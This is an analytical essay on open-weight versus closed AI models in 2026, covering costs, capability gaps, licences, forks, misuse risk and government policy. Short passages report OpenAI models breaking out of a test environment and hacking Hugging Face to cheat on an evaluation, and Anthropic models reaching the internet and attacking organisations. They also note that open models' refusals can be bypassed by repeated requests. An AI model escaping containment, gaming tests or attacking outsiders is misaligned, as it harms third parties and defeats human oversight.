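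Estimates that assume a chip is always busy make a private copy look too cheap, because the real cost depends on how many requests arrive each second. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) shows that such an estimate puts a Llama model at 24 cents per million tokens, less than a fiftieth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's price for output. According to the paper, the list price for output is also a misleading comparison, because input is typically about five times cheaper and providers give large discounts for repeated text and for work that can wait.

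Some published comparisons favour a private copy. *Compiling Agentic Workflows* describes training an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to carry out specific procedures that a business would otherwise give to a frontier model. Running it on a rented A100 cost about 65 times less per token than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the saving paid for the training within 500 conversations in every area tested. But most of that saving comes from using a small model, and a host can offer small models too. *Pay for Hints* lists the hosting company Groq's price for an 8-billion-weight Llama model as $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens, compared with $0.05 and $0.23 for the private Qwen model. A business that ran its own copy would therefore be paying for a model trained to its own needs that nobody else can withdraw.

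Buying a graphics card instead of renting one pays off only with steady use. In one comparison with a hosted service, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that an RTX 5090 handling a million tokens a day would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to recover its price. At 30 million tokens a day, which the paper considers typical of a small team, it would take under ten months.

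### How far behind open models are

Anyone who runs a private copy has to choose an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the best closed models by several months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models from different periods. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score.

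Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open models with 323, a score first reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag depends partly on the day it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day every day after that. Raschka also notes that companies may reach these scores earlier with unreleased models.

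The measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks, and other measures put it higher. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged that spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

In July, Axios reported under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The gap in hacking remained in October, when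 Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, was six to seven months behind.

For much everyday work, the gap between open and closed models hardly matters. Mozilla estimated in September that both could handle tasks that take a skilled person up to eight hours, and that closed models had an advantage on tasks of eight to twelve hours. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, so a grader would be expected to prefer its work about 63% of the time. The difference was much larger on a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. That difference would be noticeable when searching a huge legal case file but not when summarising emails.

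Restrictions on closed models can also narrow the performance gap customers experience. On Moonshot's own set of 80 coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 76.9 and K3 scored 72.9. Fable 5 passed 13 of the tasks to a fallback model and refused another. Without its safeguards, its lead might have been larger, but customers can't switch them off.

The gap is wider for models that fit on modest hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the top of an index on which the leaders were a few points apart. The best model for a single graphics card scored 23 points below the top. On a test of operating a desktop computer, Muse Glimmer scored 65.9 and K3 scored 84.8. Small models improve quickly, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer card were a year or less behind the frontier. But people who want both the freedom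 of running their own copy and the best performance need a cluster.

### Renting the same model from several hosts

Many businesses already use a middle option, renting access to an open-weight model from one of several companies that run it. Artificial Analysis lists 29 hosted versions of GLM-5.3 and 18 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it sometimes counts a company more than once. A customer who changes hosts should need to rewrite few or no prompts, because the weights stay the same.

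Using an open-weight model through a hosting company removes the worst danger of a closed model, since no single host can end access to it. But the host still sees every question, and the model it runs may not match the published weights, as the 2024 tests of Llama hosts showed. By Stallman's standard, the customer is still doing her own computing on someone else's server, unless she rents the machine and installs the model herself.

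The protection also depends on the number of hosts. Tencent's Hy4 was second on Artificial Analysis' list, but only Tencent offered it. Another company could download the weights and start a service, but until one does, an ordinary customer of Hy4 is nearly as exposed as a customer of a closed model.

A developer can also use the licence to decide who may become a host. Moonshot AI lets anyone run, change and share K3, but a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore refuse a host or set a price, which weakens the competition that protects customers. K2's licence, from July 2025 (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), required only that very large commercial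 products display the model's name. People who downloaded K2 keep those terms, but the developer can write stricter ones for each new model.

K3 is not free software, because its licence restricts one kind of business. But the licence exempts internal use, so a hospital can run K3 for its own staff without asking permission.

Such a hospital could protect itself by saving the weights, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, without running the model every day. If every host stopped offering K3, the hospital could rent the same 32 chips that Hyperstack used, for $1,536 a day, until it found a replacement. Hyperstack had K3 answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software, but it is a specialist company and had already worked out the configuration, so rehearsing the move would be sensible. Renting chips only when needed is far cheaper than running a copy all the time,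 but it is an option only for people who have saved the weights.

### What a fork of a model can and can't do

Free software users can also fork a project, as Valkey's developers did with Redis in 2024. In 2023 HashiCorp put a restrictive licence on Terraform, a program that sets up servers and networks from written instructions. Other companies and programmers copied the last free version, and within about six weeks the Linux Foundation had adopted their fork, OpenTofu. In 2024 OpenTofu added a feature users had wanted for years, encryption of the files in which the program records what it has built.

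Like HashiCorp's programmers, the people who forked Terraform had the source code and a computer to work on. They could improve the program one change at a time, each building on the last.

Someone who forks K3 can adapt the finished weights to her own work, but she can't cheaply make the model much more capable. A model's knowledge also stops at a certain date, which is 4 January 2026 for Muse Glimmer. A search engine helps with recent facts, but the fork's reasoning and programming will mostly stay the same while rival models keep improving.

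Training a successor might cost roughly $8 million in chip rental. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the job would take about 4 million chip-hours. Hyperstack charged $2 an hour for each chip.

That sum covers one successful training run, but not the failed experiments, staff or data. K3 is larger and presumably cost much more to train, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times the figure for K2.5. A large company or a government could pay such sums, and some public bodies do fund training, but volunteers could not.

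Outsiders may also lack the full outputs of a more capable model to train on, which are hard to buy. Verdict, a technology magazine, reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly on the outputs of Muse Spark, a more capable closed model. Meta used logit distillation, in which the small model learns the probabilities the large one gave to each possible next token, not just the token it chose. Anyone may fork Muse Glimmer, but only Meta can repeat this training. Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all of its token probabilities.

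### Depending on whoever trains the next model

A supplier of open weights can quickly change its policy, as Meta did. For several years Meta's Llama series was the best-known family of open-weight models, and many companies built products on it. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it launched Muse Spark, which customers could use only through Meta's API.

Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026 by releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. Raschka writes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Meta had published nothing of the kind since the Llama days. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay warning against a future in which a select few control superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).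 Meta also offered developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 but did not release its weights, which makes Zuckerberg's warning less convincing.

People who had built on Llama were much better off than GPT-4o's users, because their copies kept working. But they waited sixteen months for another open model from Meta, and it was small. They could not have forced Meta to publish Muse Spark, and no group of Llama users could have trained an equivalent the way Terraform's users built OpenTofu. Their practical choice was to move to another developer's open model.

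Most of the strongest open models came from China. Chinese developers made the top twelve models on Artificial Analysis' November list of large open-weight models. In August, according to Mozilla, eight of the top ten models by tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is a strong American alternative, but it is about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

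A European firm that leaves a closed American service for Kimi or GLM therefore still depends on a foreign company. This dependence is milder, because Moonshot can't switch off a copy on the firm's own machine. But Moonshot or the Chinese government could keep the next model closed, and American politicians have proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Alibaba already publishes some of its Qwen models and keeps others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, behind an API.

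The open models may depend on closed ones. If Anthropic was right that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax trained on millions of Claude's answers, some of the open models' progress came from access to a hosted American model. Anthropic is trying to cut off that access, and if it succeeds, the open models could fall further behind.

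## Whether models are too dangerous to hand out

Someone who has saved a model's weights can keep running them whatever its maker or a government later decides, which protects criminals as well as hospitals. Free software has always had this property, and few people worry about it because a text editor adds very little to what a criminal can already do. But a model that can break into company networks might add a lot. This is the strongest objection to applying the free software argument to AI, and in the summer of 2026 most of the large American AI companies took a public position on it.

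### Freedom 0 and safeguards

Freedom 0 covers even purposes that a program's author hates. A programmer who releases something under the GPL can't stop an army or a dictatorship from using it. Companies that host AI models do restrict how people use them, through trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, and as a last resort they can withdraw the model.

Few of these safeguards survive publication. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that filters, monitoring and bans depend on controlling access to the model, so people who run their own copy can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights, but anyone with a copy can often remove them easily through further training. CAISI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 might resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open models,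 but added that anyone hosting such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

Some developers try to keep a little control over their models through "Responsible AI" licences (RAIL), which forbid uses such as surveillance or crime prediction. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation rejected these licences as nonfree and unethical. Its licensing manager, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, argued that they give users nothing they need to control their own computing, such as the training data, and still let developers exercise power over users. The foundation preferred to fight injustice with strong copyleft licences and public support for free tools. Stallman had made a similar complaint in a message to a GNU mailing list (GNU, 2023), writing that every released model he had heard of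 came with a licence that restricted freedom 0.

The foundation's position probably reduces safety only a little. A licence won't deter someone who is already planning a crime, and The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'*, part of a handbook for researchers, notes that there are no court decisions on enforcing ethical terms in licences. Such terms might still restrain a company with a legal department. This matters somewhat because employers and police contractors are among the most likely users of surveillance software.

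A developer who believes in software freedom but thinks her model is dangerous must either keep it to herself or publish it without conditions. She may keep it because the movement has never required anyone to give out copies. Stallman's argument about servers rules out the leading companies' practice of keeping the weights and letting the public use the model under supervision. That practice is an attractive compromise for a dangerous model, because the public gets much of the benefit and the company can still act against misuse.

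### The summer of 2026

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which ranked close to the best American models, and promised to publish the model's weights on 27 July. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some American officials again wanted limits on Chinese open models. In 2025 the government had considered four measures: adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the firms on it; a security advisory to scare companies away from Chinese models; a draft order making American hosts of those models liable for breaches; and supply-chain rules. Officials who feared harm to innovation had blocked all four, but some of those officials had since left.

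David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Then on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might sanction Chinese developers that had stolen from American ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The officials also said they supported open weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

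The industry answered on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter. The letter opened with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who had challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Its signers wrote that the United States "now faces a similar choice" over AI. They argued that open weights would protect customers from lock-in, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that people can change the model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse, but they did not think this justified a ban.

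The signers argued for openness on the practical grounds of competition, cost and American leadership, not on the ethical grounds Stallman used in the 1980s.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He argued that stopping American businesses from using that government's published models would not prevent this, because it could keep its best model secret. He also feared misuse for hacking or biological attacks, but wrote that a ban would not help there either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

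He instead asked the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop the smuggling of both, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also asked that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be required to pass safety tests before release.

The government moved towards parts of this without banning anything. Early in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It explicitly places no restrictions on open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, no Chinese developer was on the Entity List over distillation. Members of Congress had proposed narrower limits. One House bill would stop federal agencies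 from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon avoid models from ten named developers and models derived from them. In November the export bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026), which is close to what Amodei had asked for on chips.

### Who signed and what they stand to gain

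The letter had 25 signers on the first day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 by 2 August. Most of the original signers had a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own copies. According to Zhou, it had also invested about $800 million in Reflection, another signer, which develops open-weight models. Microsoft, which Willison says shepherded the letter, rents out computers, and Dell sells them. Hugging Face distributes open models, and Mistral and Arcee make them. Replit and Perplexity build products on other companies' models, so they benefit when those models are cheap. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that do the same.

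Meta had its own open-weight model on the way. Mozilla has less money at stake, though it campaigns for open technology and runs products of its own. Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, wrote in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that Mozilla signed despite not always agreeing with the other companies.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend. They earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so their support is harder to explain by self-interest. But signing required little of them, since the letter did not commit any signer to publishing anything. Both companies also publish some smaller open models, and neither would have wanted to be the company that refused.

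Anthropic was the only frontier lab that did not sign. It sells only closed models, open ones undercut its prices, and it says Chinese developers have copied its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who thought Anthropic's reluctance reflected commercial strategy. The article adds that Anthropic had made much the same argument as the signatories in June, when it objected to the order that switched off Fable 5 because other models had the same capability. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic wanted to sell access to a model it still controlled. Both also help its business. Nearly everyone in the dispute argued for what would profit them, so their motives don't help much in deciding who was right.

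### Equal tools for defenders

The signers argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Security experts had made a similar case in June, when Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised a letter asking the government to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had over 40 signatures by the Sunday after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. Its signers included the chief executive of Sophos and a co-founder of Veracode, both security companies. They argued that the technique Amazon had found also worked on other leading models, so the order "has taken the best models away from defenders" without reducing any real risk. Stamos told Axios, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles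 cyber defenders*, 2026).

This letter is good evidence that defenders value strong models, but it was about a hosted model with filters, so an expert could sign it and still oppose publishing Fable 5's weights.

A better case for open weights came in July. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a security evaluation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the work. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days, and no sensitive data left the company.

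The hosted models failed here because their filters were crude. A closed-model company could partly fix that by verifying security teams in advance. But a company under attack may not have time to get verified, whereas it could immediately use a copy of a model on its own machine.

Defenders need more than models as good as their attackers', because an attacker has to find only one way in, while a defender has to repair every flaw in every system. If a town's water company and a criminal gang downloaded the same model on the same day, the gang would probably be ready to attack before the company had repaired its systems. In May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) warned that AI was finding and exploiting flaws on a scale that existing processes could not handle. Uren reports that in one three-day period in July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities, most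 of them probably found with AI.

This makes the gap between closed and open models useful, because if defenders get a closed model some months before attackers have an equally good open one, they can use that time to make repairs. AISI measured the gap using 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it did about as well as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests, since repeating a refused request a few times was enough to get past them.

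In April 2026, AISI saw a very large jump in capability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jump. If they do, and they stay no more than seven months behind closed models, they will reach that level around the end of 2026.

### Patches and capabilities

The signers also argued that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that the same would be true of AI. Heartbleed and xz support the claim about software, with some qualifications, but the claim about AI is weaker.

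A flaw in a program mainly threatens the people who run it, so they have every reason to fix it. When researchers published the Heartbleed flaw, the owner of a vulnerable server wanted the repaired version of OpenSSL and could install it that day. A dangerous ability in a published model mainly threatens other people. If researchers find that a model is good at helping people write malicious code, the developer can release a new version without that ability, and honest users may switch to it, but people who want to write malicious code will keep the old one. Amodei made a related objection when he wrote that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

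The signers had a stronger case when they wrote that closed models are not inherently safe. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, and one was unreleased. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Anthropic later reported that its own models had got onto the open internet and attacked three organisations, and neither company noticed at the time. Keeping weights secret reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but it doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while its maker is testing it.

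Krikorian doubts that a company's power to cut off users protects anyone. He points out that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, while Hugging Face already offers two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. He is right about abilities that those models already have. But if only a closed model has some dangerous ability, everyone who wants it has to become that company's customer, so revoking access works.

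### Added risk

The harm a release causes depends on what people can get without it, which is the test Siegel proposed. The Amazon jailbreak added little by that test, because other models could write the same exploit.

OpenAI ran a careful version of this test in August 2025, before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Because anyone could remove the safeguards, the company removed them itself and then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. In biology it was at most slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI was judging its own release, but it measured how capable a model a determined misuser might produce, which testing the model's refusals would not have shown.

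The best evidence on Kimi K3 comes from UK AISI and CAISI, which tested it in the week before Moonshot published the weights. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. In ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders watching, so it provides little evidence about attacks on well-run networks.

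The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public can't do that, but they can run K3 without safeguards, so the difference between what a criminal can get from K3 and from the American models is smaller than these scores suggest.

K3 therefore added some risk, but not much. Judging every release this way causes a problem, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases each made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed, every one could pass as a small addition, but together they would make success about 2.6 times as likely. A government that uses this test also needs a fixed limit.

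### Biology

Amodei's strongest argument is that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would not offset the danger, because vaccines could not be produced as quickly as the virus.

Zuckerberg discussed the same risk in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. He called for humility because there are few precedents. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wanted governments to speed up the approval of treatments and to control the physical materials, which he thought would be easier than controlling knowledge. He wrote that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples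 began to emerge.

Controlling materials is a good idea whichever side is right, because it works even against someone who already has the weights. Waiting for harmful examples is much less sensible, because a company can change course after the first bad case only if it hosts the model and hasn't published the weights.

Experiments on how much AI helps have had mixed results. In a small trial for its Claude 4 release in May 2025, Anthropic found that people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Written plans do not show whether someone could do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5% of the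 AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no help.

These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. That doesn't show that its answers would have helped an attacker.

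It may be possible to publish a capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and AISI trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents on hazardous biology from the training data. The models did as well as others on unrelated subjects, and they resisted relearning the removed topics even after further training on 300 million tokens about them. They could still use such information if someone included it in the prompt, so this safeguard is weakest against people who already know where to find it. Amodei also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which he thought might make open weights safer.

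This approach conflicts much less with freedom 0 than a filter or a restrictive licence does. The model is bad at one subject, but users may do whatever they like with it, and they can inspect and retrain it. The approach would not work nearly as well for hacking, because breaking into software takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing it.

### Concentrated power

Zuckerberg's main argument was that the greatest danger is a few people controlling the most capable AI. He asked readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now. He argued that the same is true of hacking and business. On this view, safety comes from many people and institutions with competing aims keeping each other in check.

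There are good reasons to release models openly. The June shutdown showed how quickly a government can take a hosted model away from everyone, and a company that kept its best model to itself would have an advantage nobody else could check. But the comparison to a trial does not fit someone who releases a virus, because that person does not have to persuade a judge or answer an opponent. A balance of power does not help much if one person can do the damage alone.

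Publishing weights also spreads power less than Zuckerberg suggests, because it does not give people the computers needed to run the models. He conceded that a self-improving AI system might have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposed that Meta and other companies build enough data centres that they could devote most of the capacity to people's own goals, but those people would be using hosted models. Meta was also keeping its strongest models closed at the time.

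Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that usually opposes Meta, agreed with him that people need open AI to defend themselves. It also called the essay self-serving, and suspected that Meta would use open licences to win the market and then add parts that only Meta controlled, as Google did with Android. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that he had turned the question of whether people can control AI systems into one about who owns them. Publishing a model that nobody can reliably control would not make it easier to control.

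### Which models to publish

The case for publishing most models is strong. Publishing small models, or larger ones no more dangerous than those already available to download, gives users a copy that nobody can withdraw and adds almost no danger. Amodei and Zuckerberg agree about these models. A model's country of origin is a poor reason to treat it differently, since an American criminal can misuse an American model as easily as a foreign one.

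The evidence is more evenly balanced for models that approach the frontier in hacking. In favor of release, K3 was well behind the best closed models, and the Hugging Face case shows that a security team can benefit from an open model when hosted ones refuse to help. Against it, K3 carried out one complete attack on the simulated network, and many flaws are still waiting for repair. Publishing such models some months after their closed equivalents seems better than banning them or releasing them immediately, because defenders can use the closed models to repair important systems in the meantime. This is roughly what has happened so far, but only because open developers are behind, and defenders would have no such period if an open model took the lead in hacking.

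The evidence favours keeping the weights closed for a model that could substantially help someone make a pathogen, because a company can still publish them later but cannot undo publication. Nobody has shown that such a model exists, and the laboratory trial found little effect from older models. But a developer has no good way of knowing whether its model is this dangerous until somebody tests its biological abilities with the safeguards removed.

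Testing before release is therefore the most useful of Amodei's proposals. Just Security's article also supports it, even though the article accuses him of using the distillation issue against Chinese competitors. The tests would have to be trustworthy and public. In June 2026, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. But CAISI published its results on K3 the next month.

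Somebody would also need the power to act on a bad result. The British and American testers published their findings on K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned people, but they could not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from releasing the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The Chinese government could stop Moonshot, and Uren cites reports that it was considering export limits on new open-weight models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too.

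## What governments and public bodies do about dependence

Most people and organisations can't train a frontier model, and few can afford to run one, so they need shared remedies. Governments are well placed to organise these because they can raise taxes, write rules and buy on a large scale. They also depend on hosted models. When the US government had Fable 5 switched off in June 2026, public bodies in other countries lost access along with everyone else.

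### Foundations, shared maintenance and public code

Few users of free software could maintain it alone either. They share the work and set up foundations to hold the money and deal with institutions. The browser project Mozilla had been running successfully since 1998, but institutions first approached it within weeks of its launching a foundation in 2003, according to its co-founder Baker (2026) in *Europe and Open Source AI*. The report was written for the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris.

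A foundation can also protect a project from a change of owner. The company behind the free database MySQL sold itself to a larger company, which Oracle then bought. MySQL's founders distrusted Oracle's plans, so they forked the program as MariaDB and created a foundation to look after it. A separate company that sold MariaDB later struggled, and a private equity firm bought it, but the foundation kept developing the free version.

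Shared maintenance took longer to establish. After the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the Linux Foundation persuaded Google, Microsoft and other companies to pay for neglected projects, and OpenSSL got money for two full-time developers. Germany has paid maintainers from public funds since 2022. But large American and Chinese companies, including some that Europe is trying to depend on less, supply a massive share of open-source foundations' funding and code, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026).

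The demand for public code came from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which launched the campaign "Public Money? Public Code!" in 2017. The FSFE argues that governments should publish taxpayer-funded software under a free licence, so that other public bodies can reuse it and no supplier can exploit their dependence.

The work of building a model is harder to share than the work of writing free software, because volunteers can't train a model in small pieces. A public programme has to pool money and computers instead of volunteers' spare time.

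### The European package of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Fable 5 shutdown, the European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package. It contains two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with an open source strategy and a plan for AI in the energy sector.

Under the draft Cloud and AI Development Act, public bodies would have to assess the risk of foreign control for each use of a cloud service and choose one of four levels of protection. The levels depend on who controls the service and its software, where the computers and staff are, and where the service processes AI requests. A town might choose a low level for its events calendar and a high one for police records. Public bodies would also have to favour open source when they buy cloud and AI software. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the Act before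 it becomes law.

The strategy is meant to correct how governments buy software. The Commission found that tenders often describe one proprietary vendor's product, and that requirements on bidders' size and turnover exclude most open source firms. The Commission also plans a fund for maintaining essential programs, a European capacity to fork them, and European copies of source code in case a foreign site cuts off access. Its staff already use openDesk, a set of free office programs, and it will test laptops that run alternative operating systems.

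The Commission wants the public and private sectors to raise €2 billion for open source over seven years. That is about €286 million a year, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the €264 billion it says the EU spends each year, mostly on proprietary American IT products. Most of the larger sums in the Commission's package, such as €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large computing centres, are also targets for money the EU hopes to attract, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026).

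In FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), Johannes Näder welcomed the Commission's support for public code but objected that it had set no firm milestones and provided no secure funding. He wanted half of "Europe's €264 billion in public IT spending" to go to free software. That figure, from a study for Cigref, an association of large French companies, includes much spending by private businesses, so it overstates how much public buying rules could redirect.

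The strategy may not work without binding rules. *For EU Open Source, the Budget Is the Policy* (2026) reports that member states had asked the Commission to strengthen open source requirements for EU-funded systems by 2020, and that the deadline was missed.

The strategy also defines open source as software under an approved licence, which leaves a gap for AI. A ministry could meet the definition by buying an open source chat program that sends every question to a closed model in California, and it would still lose the service if the model's maker withdrew it. Buying rules help with this kind of dependence only if they also cover the model's weights.

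### Schleswig-Holstein and the International Criminal Court

Some public bodies had left proprietary suppliers before the Commission acted. In 2024 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, a free equivalent, on about 30,000 computers. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to free programs.

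That December the state's digital ministry reported that almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on completing the change. On those figures, the savings would cover the year's spending in about seven months.

The ministry was reporting on its own policy, and its figures don't show how much working time staff lost. Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new software. Many of the remaining workplaces still needed Word or Excel because specialised programs relied on them.

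The International Criminal Court had a more urgent reason to change its software. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had ever suspended services to the court. That autumn, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, developed by a company owned by the German government.

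Such moves can also fail. Munich spent about ten years moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, and in 2017 its council voted to go back to Windows.

Schleswig-Holstein is good evidence that a government can replace ordinary office software and save money, but weaker evidence about AI. LibreOffice does nearly everything most staff did in Word, whereas an open model that fits on a ministry's own machines may do hard tasks noticeably worse than the closed frontier model it replaces.

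### Baker's report and Mozilla's plan

Baker's report, published in July, is mainly advice on how to carry out the Commission's strategy. It argues that an open licence is only the first of six things a project needs. The others are sound technology, a committed team, a fair way of making decisions together, a product people want and an organisation to take responsibility for it.

Experts still disagree about what open-source AI is, so Baker's report proposes that Europe use the Open Source Initiative's definition as the minimum for public funding. Projects that publish more of their data and code would get more money and computing time. Baker would also reserve a fixed share of Europe's public computers for open projects, and keep publicly funded work public if a company buys the organisation that made it.

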